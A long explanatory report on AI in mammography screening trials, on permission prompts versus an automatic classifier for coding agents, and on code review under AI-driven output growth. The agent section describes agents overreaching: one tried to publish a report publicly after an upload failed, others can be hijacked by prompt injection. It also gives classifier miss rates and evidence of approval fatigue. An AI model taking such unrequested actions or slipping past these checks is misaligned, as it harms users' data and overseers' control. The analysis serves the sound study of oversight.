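In MASAI a person read every image. A Spanish trial called AITIC tested leaving the low-risk ones to AI alone. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which applied two strategies to the same examinations of 31,301 women in Córdoba. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination without AI. Under the AI strategy, examinations with scores of 1 to 7 counted as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the others with the software's help.

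The AI strategy reduced readings by 63.6 per cent and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also raised the call-back rate from 4.8 to 5.5 per cent, a relative increase of 14.8 per cent. The confidence interval for that increase ran from 9.0 to 20.6 per cent, entirely above the 5 per cent the researchers had allowed, so the AI strategy failed the non-inferiority test on this measure. Allegretto wrongly reported in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that it had passed.

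Because radiologists read the low-risk images under the standard strategy, the trial also gives an estimate of what a programme would miss by leaving them unread. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives 11 cancers among 19,917 unread examinations, or about one in 1,800. Subtracting them from the totals separates the effect of not reading from the effect of reading with AI:

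| Examinations | Number | Cancers found by standard reading | Cancers found by AI strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 1 to 7, unread under the AI strategy | 19,917 | 11 | 0 |
| Scores 8 to 10, read under both | 11,384 | 187 | 228 |
| All | 31,301 | 198 | 228 |

The AI strategy missed 11 cancers by leaving images unread. All of the gain came from the images that people read, where the strategy found 41 more cancers. The roughly 220 extra call-backs came from the same images, since a woman is called back only after someone has read her mammogram.

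Readers also missed cancers that the software had passed to them. Of the 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed and standard reading found, 13 were on images that two radiologists had examined with AI support. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, compares 11 cancers missed with AI to 54 missed without it. The like-for-like comparison is 24 to 54, which still favours the AI strategy.

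Nine of the 11 cancers in unread examinations were in tomosynthesis examinations, which build up an almost three-dimensional picture of the breast. That is about one cancer per 1,000 unread tomosynthesis examinations, compared with one per 5,400 unread ordinary digital mammograms. The numbers are small, but a programme that uses tomosynthesis would be unwise to rely on the overall average, especially as the AI strategy did not noticeably raise detection in tomosynthesis examinations.

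The true number of cancers in the unread group was probably higher than 11, because standard readers miss some too. If the Spanish radiologists caught about three-quarters, as those in MASAI's standard group did, there were about 15. Counting the trial's interval cancers cannot settle the matter either. When one strategy found a cancer that the other missed, doctors treated it, so it could not appear later as an interval cancer.

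### What a reading of a low-risk image is worth

Under the standard strategy, radiologists made 39,834 readings of the low-risk examinations to find those 11 cancers, or about 3,600 readings per cancer. Across all examinations, they made 316 readings per cancer. Radiologists in a German study described below took 39 seconds on average to read an image that software had labelled normal. At that speed, finding each cancer in the low-risk group takes about 39 hours of reading.

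A health service might consider 3,600 readings worthwhile to find one cancer early, but a programme that is short of radiologists has to compare this with other uses of their time. Many Italian regions still cannot offer screening to all women aged 45 to 49 and 70 to 74, partly for lack of staff, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening*. If cancer were as common among newly invited women as among those in Córdoba, using the 3,600 readings to screen them would find about 11 cancers instead of one. It would find fewer among women in their forties, who have lower rates of cancer.

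Removing the last reader seems to account for just over half of the loss. According to ScreenPoint, only one of the two standard readers had spotted the cancer in 91 per cent of the cases the software missed, which corresponds to ten of the 11. A single reader would therefore have found about six of the 11 on average. A programme that stopped using readers for low-risk images would lose about six cancers in this population if it now uses one reader, and 11 if it uses two.

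A screening programme can miss fewer cancers by leaving fewer images unread. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* applied different AI-score cut-offs to 99,489 past examinations in Norway, including 688 in which radiologists had found cancer. Leaving examinations with scores of 1 to 5 unread would have cut reading by 55.4 per cent and missed 15 of these cancers. Raising the cut-off to 7 would have cut reading by 70.8 per cent and missed 21. The higher cut-off would therefore have left about 15,300 more examinations unread and missed six more cancers, or one for every 2,550 additional unread examinations.

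### PRAIM: a label for normal images and an alert for suspicious ones

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied a different use of AI at 12 German screening sites. Their study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. Software from the Berlin company Vara labelled 56.7 per cent of examinations as normal, but two radiologists still read every one.

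The software also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5 per cent of examinations. The radiologist first read the images without further help, which reduces automation bias. If the radiologist judged one of these examinations normal, an alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to confirm or change the decision.

With AI, radiologists found an estimated 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). The call-back rate was about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it.

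These figures need more caution than MASAI's because PRAIM was observational. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use Vara's viewer, and an examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used it. Some radiologists read the images labelled normal in Vara's viewer, then switched to other software for the difficult ones. The comparison group therefore had a higher share of women likely to have cancer.

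Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the examinations. They estimated the probability that a given pair of readers would use AI on an examination with a given label. If the probability was 90 per cent, an examination read with AI got a weight of 0.1 and one read without AI got a weight of 0.9. This method balances the two groups on reader and label, and gives the most influence to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI.

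The results depend heavily on the weighting correction. Before weighting, the AI group had a higher call-back rate, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4, and only a slightly higher detection rate, at 6.4 against 6.0. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of AI and found a difference of 0.8 per cent, close to the zero they expected. But the confidence interval ran from −9.9 to 11.6 per cent, so a bias half the size of the reported effect could have gone undetected.

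Of the 1.0 additional cancers per 1,000, 0.6 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk duct and may never do so. The increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. It is hard to tell earlier detection from overdiagnosis without data on interval cancers, which the researchers plan to report after two to three years of follow-up.

The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. These diagnoses account for most of the estimated gain. Radiologists found only 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations labelled normal in that group. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read these examinations, detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than without AI, and call-backs 15 per cent lower.

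That calculation is encouraging, but the count of 20 may be too low. In the comparison group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software had classed as normal. At that rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. Radiologists may have overlooked some because they did not expect cancer in examinations labelled normal. They spent a median of 16 seconds on these images, compared with 30 on images with no label. The lower count could also come from the way radiologists chose which examinations to read with AI.

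### Which change each study supports

All three studies used AI scores or labels to sort examinations and also gave radiologists AI help with reading. To separate the effects of these two changes, a trial would need one group in which two radiologists read every examination with AI help, and another in which AI only decided how many people read each examination.

MASAI had neither, so its higher detection rate is not evidence that fewer readers find more cancers. Removing a reader is unlikely to increase detection directly, but it could help indirectly if radiologists with less to read pay more attention or see cancer more often. In AITIC, 2.1 per cent of the examinations that people read under the AI strategy had cancers, compared with 0.8 per cent of all examinations, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect a little. The trials cannot show how much this contributed.

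A programme that wants only to find more cancers can add AI without reducing the reading done by people. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a British study, two people read every mammogram without AI. If they decided against a call-back but the software flagged the mammogram, senior readers looked again, and this extra check found 11 more cancers.

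| Study | Readers for low-risk images | Readers for the rest | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One | One or two, by score | Two readers to one, with randomisation and interval cancers |
| AITIC | None | Two | Two readers to none, without interval cancers |
| PRAIM | Two | Two, plus an alert | Adding an alert; no readers only in a calculation |

Of the three studies, only AITIC tested selective review. In MASAI, a person still read every image, but fewer images got a second reading. Lång, the lead researcher, told AuntMinnie (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*) that the team is now running the software on the standard group's past images to compare how radiologists perform on images with low and high scores. This should help show where the gains arose.

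Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled studies published up to the end of 2025, before AITIC and MASAI's final results. Detection with AI was 22 per cent higher in the non-randomised studies and 13 per cent higher in the randomised and paired trials, where the confidence interval ran from 17 per cent lower to 55 per cent higher. Ciurescu and colleagues note that confounding would produce this pattern, and conclude that the evidence supports AI for triage and as a second reader but not as a replacement for the radiologist.

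### What regulators and screening programmes allow

The official guidelines are more cautious than the trial results might suggest. In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission suggested adding AI to double reading but advised against replacing double reading with a single reader and AI. Both recommendations are conditional and rest on evidence of very low certainty.

New Italian guidelines, which are not binding, go further. They suggest using AI to choose which examinations get one reader and which get two, as MASAI did, but advise against letting AI replace the second reader altogether. Several programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, largely because they lack staff, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly*.

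On 2 September 2026 Vara announced European certification for AI that reports clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them, a role that few women in the surveys described earlier would accept. MedTech Dive reports that at least one radiologist must read all remaining examinations. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that the company's headline study tested a different use of the software. In that study, PRAIM, two radiologists read every examination.

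According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*, the certification relies on a monitoring system that sets the threshold for each screening site and tracks daily performance and any change of mammography machine. People then oversee how the AI behaves at each site instead of checking each normal result. Local monitoring makes sense because Ciurescu and colleagues found that AI accuracy varied too much between studies for a programme to assume it would get the average. But monitoring detects a missed cancer only if somebody later finds it, so a site that leaves images unread would still need to track interval cancers or have people read a random sample of those images.

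Certification allows a company to sell a product for a given use, but screening programmes still decide whether to adopt it. Germany's programme follows a binding national guideline, and Eisemann and colleagues describe two independent readers as part of its procedure. When AITIC's results appeared in March 2026, ScreenPoint, which makes the software used in the trial, stated that neither its American clearance nor its European certificate covered use without a radiologist.

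England is testing the smaller change, in which at least one person still reads every image. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported in November that the EDITH trial is due to involve nearly 700,000 women. According to its registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial will randomly allocate clinics by day to standard double reading, to AI in place of the second reader, or to triage in which low-risk images get one reader and high-risk images get two.

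The researchers will accept at most two more call-backs per 1,000 women, whereas AITIC's strategy added seven. They will also count interval cancers. Because women in England attend screening only every three years, full results on what each method missed cannot be available before late 2031 if recruitment continues until November 2028 as planned.

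## Approving the actions of coding agents: a prompt for each step or an automatic filter

A coding agent is a program that writes software and also acts on the developer's computer by running commands, changing files and contacting other services. A developer who approves the wrong command can lose a database within seconds, so the check has to come before the command runs. Developers who work with an agent can face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day.

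### Why a coding agent asks before it acts

Reviewing the finished code does not reveal everything an agent did while writing it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data, and a file read can expose secrets, without leaving a trace in the code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Code, the company's coding agent, failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead.

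Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026, gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager and, for example, use a password it found. It may make an honest mistake, such as taking a shared database for a test copy. Instructions hidden in a web page or file may hijack it, an attack called prompt injection. Or it may pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic said it did not see this in practice at the time.

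A permission prompt guards against all four. The agent shows the command it wants to run and waits for the user to approve or reject it.

### Approve every step or switch the prompts off

Until 2026, Claude Code by default asked for approval before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, this meant users could not start a large task and walk away. They could turn the prompts off, but then the agent ran with almost no checks. They could also confine it to a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, but a sandbox needs new settings for each new capability and fails when the task requires network access. Many users ended up either approving every step or turning the prompts off.

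Researchers cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between burdensome approvals and automatic decisions they had little control over.

By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active terminal users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that lets the agent run any Python program lets it do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off.

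Users who keep the prompts on may not read them. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. This was almost as common among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61 per cent) as among the others (67 per cent), and the difference could be due to chance.

Developers who knew about the dangers were not more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relies on volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, so it is better evidence that these habits are common than of their exact frequency.

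Some prompts give users too little information to judge the action. A request to run a set-up script looks routine but does not show what the script will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and prompts too uninformative to judge played a part in 31. These counts cannot show which arrangement is safer, because they leave out the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

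Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may reflect fatigue. For example, a user may click "don't ask again" on the fortieth prompt of the day because they are tired, and that choice then becomes a standing rule.

### How auto mode sorts actions

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a middle path. It sorts the agent's actions into three tiers:

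1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow, but auto mode suspends the very broad rules.
2. Changes to files inside the project go ahead, because version control, which stores earlier versions of the files, lets the user inspect and undo them.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks the action. This tier includes most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

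A coding agent may be quite likely to make a bad edit in the project and unlikely to delete a shared database, but the edit is easy to undo, while the user might never get the deleted data back.

In the March design, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that they could not influence the classifier to make a bad decision. The classifier is also supposed to interpret requests narrowly. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" (old versions of the code) does not authorise the agent to delete the copies on a shared server.

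When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user sees prompts again. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action.

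Auto mode is therefore only partly a form of selective review, because most risky actions go back to the agent without the person having to decide. Users can change this with rules that always require a prompt for certain commands, such as publishing code.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and small-team plans. By November the documentation listed auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use a special configuration for US health-privacy law.

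### What the classifier blocked and missed in March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The classifier first applies a fast filter that blocks anything doubtful, then a slower stage that reasons about the blocked actions and releases those it classifies as safe.

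| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first stage blocked, so it reduces false alarms but also lets through more actions that should be blocked. Anthropic accepted these extra misses because a filter that blocks one harmless action in 12 would keep interrupting the agent.

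At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, a session of 100 harmless actions has a 33 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms occur independently. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks something in about 10 per cent of sessions at Gusto, a customer, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful. But a session of 26 harmless actions would also have a 10 per cent chance of a block, so the figure does not show that the classifier stopped anything dangerous. A false alarm usually does little harm, because the agent tries another approach.

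The 17 per cent miss rate is much less certain than the false-alarm rate. The classifier missed 9 of the 52 actions, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 9 to 30 per cent. If a company's agents attempted 1,000 such actions in a year, between about 90 and 300 might get past the classifier. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either side would take some 220 cases, and a case can be counted only when an agent attempts something dangerous in real work and a person notices.

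The 52 actions were all ones that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do better or worse on those.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

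Whether 17 per cent is acceptable depends on what the user did before. Auto mode stops most of the dangerous actions that would otherwise have gone ahead for a user who had switched off all prompts. Anthropic conceded that it was arguably a step backwards for someone who actually read every command, and "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

### The August 2026 experiment

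To find out how many users review that carefully, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research firm, to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text was different, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

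The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining figures follow from these:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
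| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Letting either the tester or the classifier stop a command would have blocked 943, only 6 more than the classifier alone. Adding a person who reviews like these testers would therefore stop about one more in every 175 dangerous commands, and that person would also have to answer all the harmless prompts.

The second check added so little partly because people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Testers blocked 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it allowed. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 it allowed, instead of 6. A reviewer attentive enough to catch 80 per cent of those 116 would still have stopped another 93 commands.

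The testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in the session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, which is the pattern expected from approval fatigue. The classifier's blocking rate did not change with the length of the session.

Yet fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because the testers approved most of the commands from the start. If they had kept blocking 17 per cent of the commands, as they did early on, they would have blocked about 179 instead of 143, and still approved about 874. They may not have understood the commands, may not have cared what happened in a test environment, or may have stopped looking because dangerous prompts were so rare.

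### What happens in real sessions

In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. This figure alone is weak evidence for Anthropic's suggestion that many users approve by reflex, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

Claude Code can present a plan for a whole task before it starts, and users reject 39 per cent of these plans. Many of the rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since a user may just want a different design. But they show that the same users will stop and disagree when they understand a decision and care about it. Reviewing one plan also replaces many separate judgements about commands whose purpose may be unclear.

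Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. An AI model rated how severe any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting records from a live database. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

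These percentages apply only to sessions that the safety systems flagged as suspicious. The comparison is also not randomised. Anthropic advised users to keep manual approval for high-stakes infrastructure, so manual sessions may have involved live databases more often and had more opportunity for serious damage. Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of the gap might be due to chance.

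### How much weight the experiment can bear

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default. It has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer, and it reported in the same announcement that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes.

People probably performed worse in this set-up than they would at work. The testers did not own the code and had nothing to lose from a mistake. A developer whose customer database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt, but that developer's detection rate would have to be more than six times the testers' to match the classifier's.

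The experiment may also have overstated how well the classifier works, because the commands were clearly dangerous. In real work, whether an action is acceptable often depends on what the user meant. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher miss rates in independent stress tests of three products' automatic checkers, on samples as small as 24 actions. The checkers missed far fewer actions once users stated exactly what the agent was allowed to do.

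The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that routine prompts protect users, but weaker evidence about how safe the classifier is. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems customers depend on). This advice makes sense only if users review those few changes much more carefully than the testers reviewed the actions in the experiment.

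### Fewer prompts may not mean better decisions

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people are more careful when a filter sends them only the doubtful actions. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

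Some participants approved or rejected every action. Others did so only for the ten actions that an AI model had marked as doubtful, including all seven unrequested ones. A third group chose in advance whether the assistant could do things like spend money always, never or only with permission.

| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
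| Person decides on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Model selects actions for the person | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The second arrangement, selective review, cut the number of prompts by 44 per cent but the total time spent on them by only 16 per cent, because people spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of 8. The extra time did not lead them to block more. The difference between the blocking rates, 59.6 and 53.9 per cent, is small enough to be due to chance.

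The model marked every unrequested action, but people then approved 46 per cent of them. They also approved most of the marked actions that the tasks required. If the model had blocked everything it marked, as Claude Code's classifier does, it would have stopped all seven unrequested actions, along with three that the tasks required.

Setting rules in advance worked worst because most people used the rules to postpone the decision. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, and later approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. People had approved all but 15 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

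Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. A person offered travel insurance for $12 may want it, even though nobody asked the assistant to buy it. The prompts also described each action in plain language and gave the amount or recipient, which may help explain why people blocked far more than the 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's experiment. Participants had no real money or data at stake, and a session of 18 actions is too short to produce the fatigue that builds up over a working day.

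### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Developers who use agents for a long time often stop approving each step and watch the work instead. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions that predates auto mode. New users gave Claude Code full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its work steps compared with about 5 per cent for new users.

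Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. A new user who approves every step has little need to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. In the terms used earlier, the user moves from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

More interruptions do not necessarily mean better protection, though. The most common reason for interrupting an agent was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent), and another 17 per cent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, but only 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Watching an agent works well when a task drifts off course over several minutes, but it is less useful against a deletion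 that takes a second.

Wu and colleagues also found no sign that developers who give agents more freedom make up for it with other precautions. These developers generally approved actions less carefully, and there was no clear link between autonomy and safeguards such as restricting the agent's access. Only 20 per cent of developers said they logged or audited the agent's actions, so most would have trouble finding out later what they had allowed.

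### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents weakens the abilities it requires. They consider this a more fundamental problem than too many prompts.

They argue that an agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can study them, so users fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. They add that users lose skills they no longer practise, as Bainbridge warned plant operators would, and so are least able to step in when the agent fails in an unusual way.

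Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop that Bainbridge did not have to consider, though they do not measure it. AI developers often use people's approval as a sign that a system did well. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make careless approval more likely.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan is already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents are improving.

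The usage data support the objection to some extent. Experienced users have changed how they supervise, and they interrupt more often than beginners, so they don't seem to have simply withdrawn from supervision. A filter can also remove much of the repetitive approval that causes fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend letting an agent act without approval within set limits and using automated checks for properties that need no human judgement, and auto mode does something close to both.

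The evidence for fatigue is also stronger than the evidence for lasting loss of skill. The drop from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's experiment happened within a session, so a break might reverse it. For the longer-term claim, Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into other kinds of automation, developers' own accounts and early studies such as one of brain activity during essay writing. To find out whether using coding agents causes lasting loss of skill, researchers would need to test the same developers repeatedly over months. Interruption rates are no substitute for such tests, because a developer can interrupt often and still miss the dangerous commands.

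Auto mode could make a loss of skill worse by leaving users with even less to do. But people who approve 97 per cent of prompts, perhaps without reading many of them, get little practice either. To counter the loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues propose more demanding work, in which developers would regularly do tasks without AI, move between assisted and unassisted work, or write down their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation.

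They also suggest planting known errors and treating a miss as a sign that the reviewer needs a break or more training. Anthropic did much the same in its experiment when it changed one prompt per session. A company could repeat the experiment with its own developers on their own projects to learn how well they review code that matters to them. It would again need to make sure that approving the changed prompt does no harm. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge staff performance.

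## Reviewing AI-written code when output doubles

A coding agent that never runs a dangerous command can still write faulty code. Most software firms use code review, in which a colleague reads each proposed change, called a pull request, before it joins the product. The reviewer looks for mistakes and may ask for revisions before approving the change, which the author then merges into the shared code. Reviewers also learn how the code works, which helps when its author leaves.

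Suppose a team proposes 100 changes a week and its reviewers have time to read 110. If AI doubles the team's output to 200 and review time stays the same, the backlog grows by 90 changes a week. After ten weeks, 900 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait about eight weeks for review.

Review delays rise sharply well before output doubles. In the simplest queueing model, where changes arrive at random and reading times vary randomly, the average time from proposal to approval is 1 / (capacity − arrivals). If reviewers can handle 110 changes a week, the average is a tenth of a week, or four working hours, when 100 arrive. It rises to eight hours at 105 changes and a full working week at 109.

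Without more reviewers, the team can keep up with 200 changes only by spending 45 per cent less time on each or by leaving 90 unread. If the new changes are also longer, it has to cut more.

### A company that ordered a doubling

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within 12 months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company between January 2024 and April 2026.

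The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. Researchers compared developers who had started using AI with colleagues in the same months and estimated that AI had multiplied each user's output by about 1.5. This method cannot detect improvements that reached everyone at once, so the full multiplier could be as high as 2.09.

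Across the company, the number of pull requests rose 3.1 times while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Applied to the growth in volume, these shares give roughly the following numbers for every 100 pull requests at the start:

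| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed more changes than before, but the number of changes that nobody reviewed rose ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. This suggests shallower review but doesn't prove it, because a reviewer may read good code carefully and have no comments.

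Changes that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They drew 9 per cent more comments but needed no more rounds of revision. He and colleagues blame the shortage of reviewers, but a shortage should delay other changes in the same month too. AI-written changes may simply be harder to check, or the company may have used AI for more complicated work.

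Review has become less detailed elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI use continued to receive a human review. But reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines fell by about half from early 2024, for both AI-written and other code.

### What reversals fail to measure

When a change causes trouble, developers can undo it with another change, called a revert. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly at the company. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is reasonable, because developers would probably have undone more changes if reviewers had begun to let through obviously broken code.

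However, developers reverse a change only if they notice the fault and decide to undo it rather than repair it. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests of all kinds. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. That test misses faults that colleagues repair or that are found later.

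Reversals don't capture security holes that nobody has exploited yet, or working code that will be hard to modify next year. The share of changes reversed can also stay steady while the number of failures grows. Reversals per developer rose 1.4 times, and customers are affected by the number of failures, not their share of all changes.

The measure also counts reversals without linking each one to the change it undid, so it cannot show whether changes nobody read failed more often than changes a person reviewed. The company would need to know this before cutting review further.

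### Whether review explains the gap between code and releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted autocomplete and both of the later kinds of agent increased their output by these factors:

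| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related edits) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, thus rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor A and human effort stays fixed, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

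[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ.

Here θ is the weight of the previous stage's output, and σ measures how easily that output can replace human effort. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3. If θ is one half, for example, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26 per cent.

Human effort in this model includes coordination and design decisions as well as review, so the estimate does not show how much of the limit is due to review. The largest drop in gains, from 17.3 to 2.5 times, comes before review begins, between lines of code and pull requests, possibly because AI uses more lines to do the same job.

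Review could account for some of the fall from 2.5 to 1.3 times, but part of that fall may not be a loss. A team that releases monthly can put twice as many changes into each version without releasing more often.

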